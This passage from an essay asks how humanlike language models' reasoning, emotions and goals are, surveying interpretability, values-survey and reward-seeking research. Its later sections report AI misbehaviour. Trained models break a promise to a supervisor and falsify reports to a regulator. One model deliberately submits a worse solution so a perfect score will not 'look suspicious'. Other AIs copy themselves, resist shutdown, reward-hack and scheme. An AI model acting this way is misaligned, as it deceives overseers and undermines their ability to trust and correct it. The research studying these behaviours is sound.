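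Some of the evidence turned out to be an artefact. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can look more alike purely by chance. Suppose two unrelated networks produce *d*<sub>x</sub> and *d*<sub>y</sub> numbers for each input. With *n* inputs, a basic measure of how strongly they vary together still averages *d*<sub>x</sub>*d*<sub>y</sub>/(*n* − 1), not zero, so wider networks get higher scores. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. For networks with 30 and 40 layers, that means 1,200 comparisons, and the highest score will look high even if the networks are unrelated.

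To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs of one network so that they no longer matched those of the other, recalculated the score many times, and counted only the similarity above chance levels. Most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement disappeared. The networks still matched in which inputs they placed close together, even when comparing image and language models, but not in the distances between those neighbours. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that correcting the highest score across all layers can itself remove the overall agreement, and that the question is still open. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that models trained on large datasets could develop similar useful structures without converging on reality itself.

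Systems that share concepts may still reason with them differently. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 16 language models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness, and scored the similarity between models from 0 to 1. The average was 0.875 in the layers before a model had settled on an answer, but fell to 0.274 in the later layers. The high early figure is suspect, because models with random, untrained weights scored 0.864 against one another, compared with 0.612 for trained models. But chance similarity from a network's width can't easily explain the drop, since the width is the same in every layer. If the models differ this much in how they reach an answer, they can't all be reasoning in the same humanlike way.

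Mathematics was a partial exception. In the other subjects, the models were generally most alike on problems that most of them got wrong, but in mathematics they were most alike on the easy problems. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed must use similar ones. This explanation, which they proposed only after seeing the results, is close to Minsky's argument.

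Comparisons with brains are more direct evidence about human concepts. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) reviews the finding that image-recognition networks predict much of the activity in a part of the macaque brain that responds to objects, with earlier layers matching earlier visual areas. Macaques don't read, so human writing can't explain that match, though people did choose what the networks learned to recognise. The match may not hold as networks improve, since a 2023 paper that Binz and colleagues cite reported that image networks became worse models of the same brain area as they grew more accurate.

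The evidence for language is thinner. *The Platonic Brain* (2026) notes that concepts people use in similar contexts tend to produce similar brain responses. A network that learns from those contexts could therefore learn a humanlike arrangement of concepts. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) predicts from the Platonic hypothesis that larger models, and models that handle both images and text, should match brain data better. *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition* (2025) compared eight language models with electrical activity recorded from the scalps of 25 people as they completed abstract patterns. It reports signs of a match, but 25 people is a small sample for such an indirect measurement.

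The internals of a single model give clearer evidence that its concepts are more than words. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes asking Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The same internal features for smallness and oppositeness became active each time, and the model put the result into the language of the question. Claude probably learned these concepts from human writing. That makes language models a poor test of whether a mind with no human data would share our concepts, but it is a good reason to expect that these models do.

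### How models add, and how they say they add

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, have looked closely at arithmetic because its intermediate steps are easy to define. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features represents the numbers as near 36 and near 60 and produces a total near 92. Another represents their last digits, 6 and 9, and uses what amounts to a memorised table to find that the answer must end in 5. The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

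When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They found no sign of this procedure in its internal computation. The model had learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, but it had no such guide when it learned to compute them.

The lookup feature also turned up in unexpected places, such as a list of academic references, where it helped predict the year after a mention of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year of a volume is 1959 plus the volume number, which gives 1995 for volume 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for numbers ending in 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. A human reader would be unlikely to date a reference this way, but it is an obvious method for a network that has to predict every character.

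Other research also finds that language models use shortcuts where people use a procedure. According to *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026), models often represent a number by its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 or 100, and a 2025 study found that they do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". The paper also reports that accuracy collapsed on longer sums despite good internal access to numbers. By contrast, a child who understands carrying can, with patience, add numbers of any length.

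Lindsey and colleagues' method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try. It examines a simplified stand-in for the network, so they check the results by altering the original. The model's way of adding partly resembles how people add. People also memorise single-digit sums, and many estimate before they calculate.

People also misreport their own thinking. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary on later work at Anthropic, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) recall experiments on choice blindness, in which people explain choices they never made. Claude's false account of carrying the 1 resembles such an explanation, though the cause may be different. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that models learn from examples of people describing their own minds, so they can produce convincing self-descriptions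 without any self-examination.

Writing out the steps before answering is different from explaining an answer afterwards. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) studied addition at successive stages of post-training in Olmo-3-7B, a small model whose developers publish its training history. Dalton could read the carries from the network's internal activity, but changing that activity rarely had the effect that the schoolbook method predicts. In 64 matched pairs of problems, flipping a carry should have changed only one digit of the answer. One technique produced this result in 8 cases with the fully trained model, and another never did. This may mean that the carries play little part in the hidden calculation, but Dalton notes that the techniques may have missed the right place.

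The written steps seemed to matter more. When Dalton gave one version of the model another version's working, the fully trained version's working led to better answers whichever version read it. Preventing the fully trained version from looking back at statements about carries also disturbed its later predictions more than hiding random passages did. So a model may follow the human procedure in writing while using unfamiliar shortcuts for each small step. However, written working does not always describe what the model did. When researchers at Anthropic asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that they found no trace of, and when they supplied a hint, it sometimes worked backwards from the suggested answer.

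Some silent reasoning proceeds in recognisable steps. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes patterns of internal activity in Claude that are each linked to a word the model might later say. When Claude completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the pattern for "spider" appeared, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. When they removed the most active of these patterns throughout, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled facts, but its performance on problems with several steps fell almost to zero.

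Claude's reports about these patterns are also more reliable than its account of how it adds. The researchers asked it to think silently of a sport, saw "soccer" in its internal activity, and replaced it with "rugby". Claude then said it had been thinking of rugby.

The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of human consciousness that Dehaene and Naccache helped to develop. In the theory, many specialised processes run unconsciously in the brain, and information becomes conscious when it enters a small channel that they can all use. Most of Claude's processing also bypasses the channel. When the researchers changed "Spanish" to "French" in the channel, Claude misnamed the language of a Spanish passage but went on writing in perfect Spanish. According to the commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated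 some of the findings on another company's model or an openly available one.

This arrangement emerged in training without anyone designing it, and Dehaene and Naccache suggest that brains and machines may both arrive at a workspace because it is a universal solution for flexible thinking. They also list important differences. The brain sustains a thought through loops of activity, whereas the network processes each piece of text in a single forward pass. Claude can consult every earlier word of a conversation equally easily, but the conversation leaves no lasting memory in its connections. It also has no body to give it a place in the world or to feel pain. The comparison is most convincing for how processes share information, and much less so for what it would be like to be the system.

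### Emotion concepts without a lasting mood

A language model can more easily predict what an angry customer will write next if it represents anger. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about characters who felt that emotion. They then averaged the model's internal activity over the stories for that emotion and subtracted the average over the stories for all the emotions. The result is a vector, a direction in the model's activity that stands for that emotion.

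The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. The vector for "terrified" was more active when a user mentioned taking 8,000 milligrams of the painkiller Tylenol, a dangerous dose, than when the dose was 1,000 milligrams, although the user claimed to feel great both times. Similar emotions have similar vectors. The vectors differ mainly in how pleasant the emotion is, and also in how intense it is. Psychological studies of human emotion find the same two main dimensions. For the 45 emotions that also appeared in a human study, the correlations with people's ratings were 0.81 for pleasantness and 0.66 for intensity.

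Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this layout surprising, and suspect that a simple analysis of the words alone would produce something similar. The effects on behaviour are better evidence that the emotion concepts affect how the model works. The researchers asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to rate each activity, much as chess players are rated from their games. When they strengthened the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity, its rating rose by 212 points on average. Strengthening "hostile" lowered it by an average of 303. The vectors also influenced how often the model flattered users, cheated on tasks or resorted to blackmail in test scenarios. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore speak of "functional emotions", but stress that this does not imply that the model feels anything.

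A person who is insulted at breakfast may still be irritable at lunch. The researchers looked for a similar lasting state in Claude and did not find one. The emotion vectors mostly follow the emotion relevant to the current phrase, whether it belongs to the user, the assistant or a character in a story. A detector trained to pick up a speaker's underlying mood worked on invented dialogues, but among ordinary documents it responded to ones with little emotional content. The model may instead reconstruct a speaker's mood when needed by looking back at the earlier text. If so, it has something like human emotions in how they affect its choices, but they persist through a different mechanism.

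### "Extremely human", or only capable

Jacob Cannell, who has written about brains and neural networks since 2015, argued in an online debate that language models are "extremely human, not alien at all". He said that brains and language models learn from much the same data by trying to predict it, and so arrive at similar internal models. He added that training one network on another's output copies much of the original, and that human text is the output of human brains. He therefore saw a language model as something like human software on different hardware, with human biases and limitations. He agreed that intelligent life from another planet would be more alien than language models. He did not think being humanlike made the models safe, since humans are dangerous too.

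One of Cannell's opponents replied that his argument would also apply to an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power, which would learn from the same data with the same objective but work nothing like a brain. Cannell answered that such a predictor would effectively recreate human brains inside itself to predict their words. His opponent objected that containing a simulated person is not the same as thinking like one.

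The objection is sound, because the data and the objective largely determine what a system must work out, but not how it does so. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, was trained on many explanations of carrying the 1 and still developed another way to add. Cannell's argument is much stronger for concepts, because a network can hardly predict what people will write without learning them. It also fits the finding that base models keep getting better at predicting human behaviour.

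*AI Capability isn't Humanness*, by three cognitive scientists at Roundtable, defends the opposite view. Roundtable sells software for telling humans from machines, so it has a commercial interest in the difference, but the argument does not depend on that interest. People think under tight limits. The brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons and at least 10<sup>14</sup> connections, but its signals are slow, its energy is limited, and a person can keep only a few new ideas in mind at once. Someone writing an email draws on a small set of personal memories and perhaps a minute of thought, while a language model draws on patterns from billions of texts and can consult the whole conversation at once. The paper argues that these different limits lead to different methods, even when the resulting emails are the same, and that human and AI methods will grow further apart as AI improves.

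Roundtable is right about the physical differences, and the addition results illustrate its point about methods. But it overstates the contrast between step-by-step human thought and models that process everything in parallel. According to Dehaene and Naccache, Claude's workspace holds only about six coherent ideas, and its layers carry out calculations one after another. Roundtable also says that training on human feedback changes what models say but hardly affects how they process information. But Anthropic found that post-training changed the workspace. When a user mentioned a dangerous dose of medicine without appearing to notice the danger, "WARNING" appeared in the post-trained model's workspace while it was still reading the message, but in the base model's workspace only after the reply had begun.

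The prediction that models will become less humanlike as they improve has mixed support. Binz and colleagues found the opposite for base models, but their results for post-trained models, the ones people mostly use, agree with it. The cognition claim is about advanced AI, so the direction of change matters as well as how humanlike models are now. If developers focus more on rewarding correct answers, later models may behave less like people even as pretraining teaches them more about human behavior. Training can also make models more humanlike, as it did with Centaur, but few customers want an assistant that makes human mistakes.

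## What makes a goal humanlike, and what is known of language models' goals

A goal, like a way of thinking, can be humanlike in some respects and strange in others. To compare an AI's goal with human goals, one can ask what the goal is about, how the AI pursues it, how far ahead the AI looks in doing so, and whether any real people have the same goal.

People mostly want things like food, company, safety, status, knowledge and the welfare of their children. Hardly anyone values the number of paperclips in existence for its own sake.

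An agent can also pursue an ordinary thing in a strange way. A keen stamp collector still stops for dinner, worries about the price, and cares less about the thousandth stamp than about the first. A maximiser values the thousandth just as much and has no other goals to weigh against it. Capping the quantity may not help. Suppose a machine's only goal is to have a thousand paperclips, and it always chooses the action that makes this most likely. After it has counted a thousand, there is still a tiny chance that it miscounted, so it counts again, then builds a better counting machine, and never has a reason to stop. People limit their effort as well as the quantity they want, and most decide at some point that they have done enough.

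People think decades ahead when they save for retirement or worry about their grandchildren, but few care much about the state of the galaxy in a billion years. If an agent counts each year as 5 per cent less important than the year before, it gives an outcome a century away 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6 per cent, of the weight it gives the same outcome today. An agent that did not discount the future might sacrifice everyone alive today for a slightly better distant future. A goal can also have an unusually short horizon and concern only the task in hand.

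Even if a goal seems ordinary in all these ways, it may be one that nobody has, because familiar parts can combine into something new. Whether a goal is humanlike also depends on which people it is compared with. Among eight billion people, someone may have a goal very far from the average person's.

### Sand, Tuesdays and saints

Bostrom describes an AI that only wants to count the grains of sand on Boracay. This goal is strange because of its subject. Whether it is strange in other ways depends on details he left open, such as whether the AI counts each beach once and switches itself off or recounts forever to be sure. In either case, the AI differs from a person who spends every weekend counting sand, because the person also wants other things, such as food.

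In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the usual way, unless they fall on a Tuesday. On Monday he would rather arrange agony for the next day than accept a slight ache on Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds the agony as much as anyone would. He has the very human goal of avoiding pain, and he plans ahead sensibly. Only his indifference to future Tuesdays is strange, and no real person seems to share it. Bostrom used the example to show that someone can be highly intelligent and still have a preference that many philosophers would call irrational, since the man could be excellent at getting what he wants.

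Bostrom thought that people seem to value their survival partly as an end, while an artificial agent might value it only as a means or not at all. An AI that valued survival as an end would have at least one humanlike goal, though it might want to preserve something unfamiliar. A program can make exact copies of itself, so it may care little about any one copy. Bostrom suggested that for such agents, survival might consist in large part of keeping the same goals.

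Reward is harder to classify. In training, it is the score a model receives for its attempt at a task. Chasing a score can be humanlike, since students work for marks and gamers play for high scores. But most students want good marks because they lead to a job, a parent's approval or a feeling of being clever. An agent that wanted the score itself, whatever it measured, would want something few people care about. Its final goal might also be much shorter-term than most people's. *Fitness-Seekers*, by the California AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting a high reward on the current episode, which is a single attempt at a task.

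Finally, an AI could care about every stranger as much as about its own makers, never tire of helping, and place no value on its own existence. Kindness is a human value, and some people come closer to this ideal than others, but probably nobody has fully lived up to it. Judged by the aims people actually have, these values are nonhuman.

A nonhuman goal is not always harmful. Few people would mind living beside such a saint, or beside a machine that counted sand with one camera and stopped at dusk. People have wanted revenge, empires and the extermination of their neighbours, so giving an AI humanlike goals would not always make it safe. Even the wish to survive could make an AI dangerous, because the AI might resist being switched off when switching it off was best for everyone else.

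### Whether a language model has goals at all

We can classify a system's goals only if it has some. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, has complained that AI safety researchers too readily assume that any sufficiently capable problem-solver will resemble an animal, with one point of view, one stream of actions and a stake in its own survival. Animals are like that because evolution worked on bodies that had to survive to reproduce, and AI systems have no such history. Drexler regards even the theorist's "rational agent" as anthropomorphic, because people invented it as an idealised model of human decision-makers. He thinks that AI systems could resemble animals but don't have to, and that the field has neglected safer ways of organising intelligence.

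Someone who predicts that an AI will have an alien goal, such as counting grains of sand, assumes that it will be like a person in having goals, as does someone who predicts a vengeful robot. In his 2012 paper, Bostrom allowed that a highly intelligent system might be so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponded to beliefs or desires. He also suggested that an agent may not really have a set of motivations unless they are integrated with the way it makes decisions.

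Drexler is right that capability does not require goals. A model could translate a paragraph better than any person without wanting anything. His complaint applies less well to what companies are building, because they increasingly train language models to work on long tasks, choose their own steps, and try something else when a step fails. This training encourages behaviour directed at a result. Drexler would point out that developers choose to train models this way, and that such behaviour does not follow from intelligence.

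There may also be better words than "goal" for what happens inside a model. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, argues that the usual language for describing models holds back research, and proposes talking about cognitive patterns. These are computations inside an AI that influence its actions, often only in particular contexts. For example, a robot might have a pattern that makes it grab any trash in the middle of its field of view. If it never looks behind the sofa, it probably has only this habit, although an observer might conclude that it wants a clean room. Similarly, the difference between Yudkowsky's two adding machines appeared only when they were given an unfamiliar number.

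A language model could have many such patterns and no final goal that ties them together. It could also have a goal in one setting and not in another, or produce a persona that has goals while the network itself has none. The best evidence of a goal would be that a model reaches the same result by different means in different circumstances, and gives up other things to get it. Researchers have more often asked models what they value, which is easier.

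### What models say they value

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, compared 106 language models with about 95,000 people who had answered the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire on religion, politics, economics and social life. They asked each model 242 of the survey's questions in each of 625 imagined situations. They converted the models' and people's answers into scores on the ten basic values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. Each answer raised or lowered the scores for the values that the researchers judged relevant to the question.

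Each set of ten scores is a point in a ten-dimensional space, so a model's distance from the average human can be measured. The average distance for people was 0.527. Most of the well-known commercial models were much farther away, including GPT-5 (0.974), Kimi K2 (0.945) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (1.505). Exceptions included Claude Opus 4.6 (0.608), Doubao 1.5 (0.536) and a small model from the Hunyuan family (0.410), which was closer to the human average than a typical person is.

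Zhang and colleagues concluded that advanced models lie outside the observed range of human values. They based this on a comparison with countries. They treated each model's answers, and each country's, as a cloud of points with an average and a spread, and measured the distance *W* between two clouds by

*W*<sup>2</sup> = (distance between the averages)<sup>2</sup> + (a term for the difference in spread).

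The two most different countries were 0.484 apart, and most models were farther than that even from the country they most resembled. About 92 per cent of the squared gap came from the difference in averages.

But a country's average is a strict standard for an individual mind. Averaging over thousands of people largely cancels out individual oddities, so countries lie closer together than people do. The average distance for individuals, 0.527, is larger than the largest gap between countries. Many ordinary people might therefore be unlike any country's average. Compared with individuals, the two Claude models in the published results look unusual but hardly inhuman, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's distance is nearly three times the average person's.

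Zhang and colleagues sorted the survey's respondents into five types, and most of the leading commercial models were closest to the rarest, the Dynamic Challenger. This type accounts for 10.5 per cent of people and scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction. The researchers describe it as the socially endorsed edge of human values, and suggest that training has amplified the preferences that people present most favourably. That description is a little odd for a type that scores high on power, which in Schwartz's theory means status and control over others, but power was not among the top three values of any commercial model. Stimulation usually was, often along with self-direction or hedonism. Seeking excitement and pleasure is not especially virtuous, so the models' answers may be less idealised than the researchers suggest.

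In Schwartz's theory, the ten values form a circle. Neighbours such as tradition and conformity tend to go together, while people who prize power usually care less about universalism, on the opposite side. Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, told seven language models to imagine being a person who greatly values one of the ten, such as power, and gave them a standard 40-item values questionnaire. They repeated each prompt 100 times and combined the answers into simulated populations. They used the correlations between values to draw a map for each population, and measured how closely it could be aligned with the human map. The scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.88, where 1 is a perfect fit, and every model reproduced the circle.

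The simulated people also behaved much like real ones in some respects. In a game where players weigh their own gain against a gift to charity, the relations between values and choices correlated with the human pattern at 0.78 on average. For everyday helpfulness, the average correlation was only 0.39, and one small Llama model showed no resemblance to the human pattern.

These results show that language models know which values go together in people, as they must to write convincing characters. We can't infer from this what the models themselves value, because the same network played both the status-seeker and the altruist. A model with an entirely alien goal could score very well on this test if it understood people well enough. Yehudai and colleagues make no claim about the models' inner states.

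An agent's beliefs about the world affect what it does with its goals, and these beliefs may be changing too. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) compared eight models' answers to an 18-item questionnaire with those of 5,171 adults. The questionnaire measures belief that the world is good, safe, enticing and alive, where "alive" means animate and full of intention instead of mechanical. As a group, the models scored below the human average on all four scales, with the smallest gap on "enticing" and the largest on "alive", but Claude Opus 5 scored close to the human average on the other three.

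To find the source of the models' negative ratings of the world, Lopez-Sola and colleagues compared the base model Llama 3.1 70B with its post-trained version. The base model rated the world about as good, safe and alive as people do, and the post-trained model scored significantly lower on all three. They suggest that a model which has learned to anticipate harm in users' requests may come to represent the world as more dangerous. The result agrees with Binz's finding that post-training makes models less like people, but it comes from a single pair of models.

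The difference is not enormous. The researchers define the human range as one standard deviation either side of the average, so if the scores follow a bell curve, about one person in six falls below it. The human sample was also self-selected and mostly American. In any case, a bleak view of the world is compatible with many goals. Two guards may agree that a neighbourhood is dangerous even if one wants to protect the residents and the other to rob them.

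### Why the answers may not match the actions

Questionnaires written for humans can only detect the goals they ask about. The World Values Survey has no question about paperclips, and a machine that cared about nothing else would still receive a score for tradition and benevolence. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their instruments may miss nonhuman features of a model's values. A model's similarity to a human type on these questionnaires is therefore weak evidence against the goal claim.

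A model's answers also depend heavily on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues used an instruction to raise one Qwen model's score for power from 0.44 to 0.85. Some values were more stable, such as universalism and benevolence, which changed little under imagined social pressures. But a goal that changes with a sentence of instructions looks more like part of a role than a final goal.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues also found a case where models' words and actions didn't match. The researchers told models they were tax accountants who helped clients evade taxes. This changed more of the models' answers about human nature, morality and society than telling them they were honest accountants, philosophers or AI agents. But the share of safe responses to 300 hazardous questions about chemistry, biology and similar subjects rose sharply, although one might expect a model playing a dishonest accountant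 to be more willing to help with dangerous requests. The models became more cautious in general, and refused more harmless requests too.

A questionnaire does not distinguish final goals from instrumental ones. A model that says it values honesty may care about honesty, or it may have learned that such answers earn approval. Telling these apart requires changing what honesty leads to and checking whether the model stays honest. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, designed an experiment like this.

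### Models that follow the grader

The experiment concerns reinforcement learning, a part of post-training. A model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Developers use the score as a proxy for what they want. A model might learn to do what they want, or it might learn to work out what the grader will score highly. The two look the same as long as the grader gives high scores to what the developers want.

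Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-hacking, doing something unintended that earns high reward, from reward-seeking, reasoning about what will earn reward and acting on it. A model can do either without the other. A well-known game-playing AI drove a boat in circles instead of finishing the race, because this earned more points. It was reward-hacking, but it had no concept of reward to seek. A coding model may consider writing a program that only produces the answers the tests check for, suspect that a grader would catch this, and solve the problem properly instead. It is reward-seeking, although its behaviour is exactly what its developers wanted.

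To detect reward-seeking, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about their graders. They wrote collections of fake articles, papers and textbook passages. In one, the grader rewards a certain way of writing a loop in a program, while OpenAI's leadership prefers another. A second reverses these preferences. They trained one copy of a model on each collection, then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks that didn't mention the preferences.

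The information could have gone in the prompt, but a capable model might not believe that OpenAI's leadership has strong views about loops. It might also recognise the prompt as a test and do whatever would make it look good. In one example, a model saw a stated grader preference as a trap and followed OpenAI's leadership instead.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, define the result as a difference between two rates:

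grader gap = (how often the model uses style A when the grader likes A and the developer likes B) − (how often it uses A when the grader likes B and the developer likes A).

For instance, if a model used style A 80 per cent of the time when the grader liked it and 20 per cent when the developer did, the gap would be 60 points. A model that ignored both would have a gap of zero, and one that followed the developer would have a negative gap. Comparing two copies matters because a single collection of documents might make a style more common just by mentioning it often.

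The researchers applied this to copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The models' tendency to side with the grader, averaged over three features of coding style and 14 sets of coding tasks, grew during training. When the researchers set two other authorities against each other, such as users and developers, the results changed much less during training, so the models had become more responsive to graders in particular rather than to authority in general.

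The researchers then repeated the experiment, this time testing honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and its task then turned out to require that tool. A copy from late in training broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent when they described one that rewarded honesty. For a copy from earlier in training, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. They saw the same pattern in a second test, where a model faced penalties unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

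This is much better evidence of a goal than a questionnaire. The late copy kept or broke its promise depending on which it believed the grader would reward, which is the sign of a goal that Yudkowsky described. Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on models whose dispositions they already knew. When they trained three models to flatter the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, the method identified the right authority each time on short programming tasks. A model that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack had a gap of 86 points on one coding feature, compared with 33 for the original. Another trained reward-hacker changed far less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had not absorbed the habit as deeply.

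The models' written reasoning would have been a poorer guide. In tests aimed at reward-seeking, two copies of o3 mentioned graders in 30 to 32 per cent of their transcripts, but did what a grader would want in 39 to 42 per cent. Sometimes the reasoning was open. When a user asked for a random odd number and a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, a late copy reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

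It is uncertain whether reward is a final goal for these models. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might care about the grader's approval for its own sake or as a way to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding further changes to itself. Their measure gives the same result in both cases. One possible test is to convince a model that a grader is still scoring its work but that the score will have no further effect. A model that wanted approval only as a means should then lose interest in it. However, models have become good at noticing when they are being tested, and a model that suspects a test may behave as it thinks the testers want.

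Reward-seeking may also depend on the setting. Højmark and colleagues think a model could reason about graders on coding tasks that resemble its training but rely on simpler habits in everyday chat. If so, "wants reward" describes how a model behaves in some situations rather than a goal it has in all of them. The copies of o3 also had not gone through safety training, so they may differ from the models the public uses.

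Not every model trained this way becomes a reward-seeker. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published copies from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This does not refute the o3 result, because the models and their training differ, but it is still unclear what about o3's training produced the change.

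The variety of training tasks may help explain which habits a model learns. Suppose a developer has enough computing power for a million attempts. If these are spread evenly over ten kinds of task, a habit that works on only one kind has 100,000 chances to be rewarded. If they are spread over 10,000 kinds, it has only 100. Working out what the grader wants can be rewarded on every kind of task, so that habit can have a million chances in either case.

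*Physics of RL* explores this idea with a simplified mathematical model. In this model, sufficiently diverse training can make reasoning about reward dominate by the end, even if it is very unlikely at the start. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability requires the diversity to grow by a roughly constant factor. This is only a toy model, but it suggests how developers could produce an unintended goal without putting anything resembling it into the training data. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at several organisations, develops a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which offers a way to test such arguments on real models.

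### What recorded misbehaviour was for

Real incidents also provide evidence. Carlsmith's 2025 essay considered what AIs seemed to be trying to achieve when they deceived people, tried to copy themselves to other computers or resisted being shut down. Most seemed to have aims that people can recognise. Some were trying to be helpful, prevent harm or finish the task, while others had slipped into a different but familiar persona. A few may have come to want power or survival for its own sake. Carlsmith had not yet seen an especially worrying case of an AI going rogue to pursue a truly strange goal, but he warned that this could change quickly.

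Later incidents often fit this description. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Students who cheat sometimes do the same. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current models taking similar shortcuts to score well, such as training on the test questions or playing down problems with their work. It calls this misbehaviour somewhat incoherent, but says it increasingly looks as if it comes from a motive to perform well in training and evaluation.

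Carlsmith's observation counts against the idea that today's models have many bizarre goals, but investigators are more likely to notice goals they can recognise. If a model pursued something that no person has ever wanted, its actions might look like random errors. Many incidents also happened in tests where the prompt gave the model a recognisable goal.

In the promise experiment, the late copy of o3 broke its word to finish a task, but it usually kept its word when it thought the grader rewarded honesty. A model whose goal was to finish the task would have broken the promise whatever it believed about the grader. The familiar explanation, that the model wanted to finish the task, is therefore easy to reach but wrong.

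Carlsmith's own reservation came from earlier work on scheming (an AI hiding what it is really trying to do). Some of the private reasoning that Apollo Research and OpenAI published in that work gave him a "fairly creepy" impression of a strange and alien mind, though he thought how to interpret it was an open question. Strange reasoning is more direct evidence for the cognition claim than for the goal claim, since a model could reason as no person would and still have a humanlike goal, such as getting a good grade.

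## Whether a mind can think like a human and want something else

A mind that reasons like a person but wants something no person wants is harder to spot than one that reasons strangely, because its conversation can seem entirely normal. Writers have imagined such a mind several times, and have also imagined one that reasons strangely but wants what people want. The other two combinations, in which reasoning and goals are both human or both alien, are more familiar.

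| | Human goals | Nonhuman goals |
|---|---|---|
| **Humanlike thinking** | A faithful computer copy of a person's brain | A species that lives to sort pebbles |
| **Nonhuman thinking** | The Friendly AI that Yudkowsky hoped to build | The paperclip maximiser that runs an unreadable search |

All four are imaginary. They can show that a combination makes sense when someone spells it out, but not that anybody could build it.

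### Pebble-sorters, Babyeaters and brain-like machines

In Yudkowsky's *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008), people think the most important thing in the world is to build correct heaps of pebbles and scatter incorrect ones. A heap is correct if it has a prime number of pebbles, but they can't say this, and the reader has to work it out from the story. The people's early heaps held 23 or 29 pebbles. The leader Biko then built a heap of 91, which is 7 × 13, and declared it correct. Educated opinion took centuries to turn against him. Much later, two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957, which is 19 × 103. The war ended when a philosopher put a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19.

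Apart from their concern with pebbles, these people are very like us. They follow charismatic leaders, feel sad when they scatter a beautiful heap that turned out to be wrong, and argue about whether progress exists. Heap Relativists hold that opinions about pebbles change without improving, a view most people find despairing. The pebble sorters think eating, mating and working are justified only because they help with the sorting, so correct heaps are their final goal.

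The story satirizes people who expect a superintelligence to be good. The pebble-sorters are about to build one, and most of them are sure it will see at a glance which heaps are correct. If Biko had built a machine to make as many heaps of 91 as possible, they say, it would have become clever enough to rewrite its own goal and make heaps of 101 or 103. A human reader can see that the machine would soon learn that 91 is 7 × 13 and that its makers' descendants prefer primes, but that neither fact would give it a reason to stop.

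Yudkowsky wrote the novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) partly to illustrate points about the nature of morality. In its opening chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens*, a human starship meets crystalline creatures that eat most of their children, at an age when the children can talk and beg for their lives. Their ancestors produced far more offspring than they could feed. Tribes that killed some of their young raised more survivors, so they treated any parent who hid a child as a traitor. Technology later allowed each parent to have only one child, but the Babyeaters refused to do so. The killing was no longer needed to prevent starvation, but they wanted to continue, which suggests that it had become a final goal.

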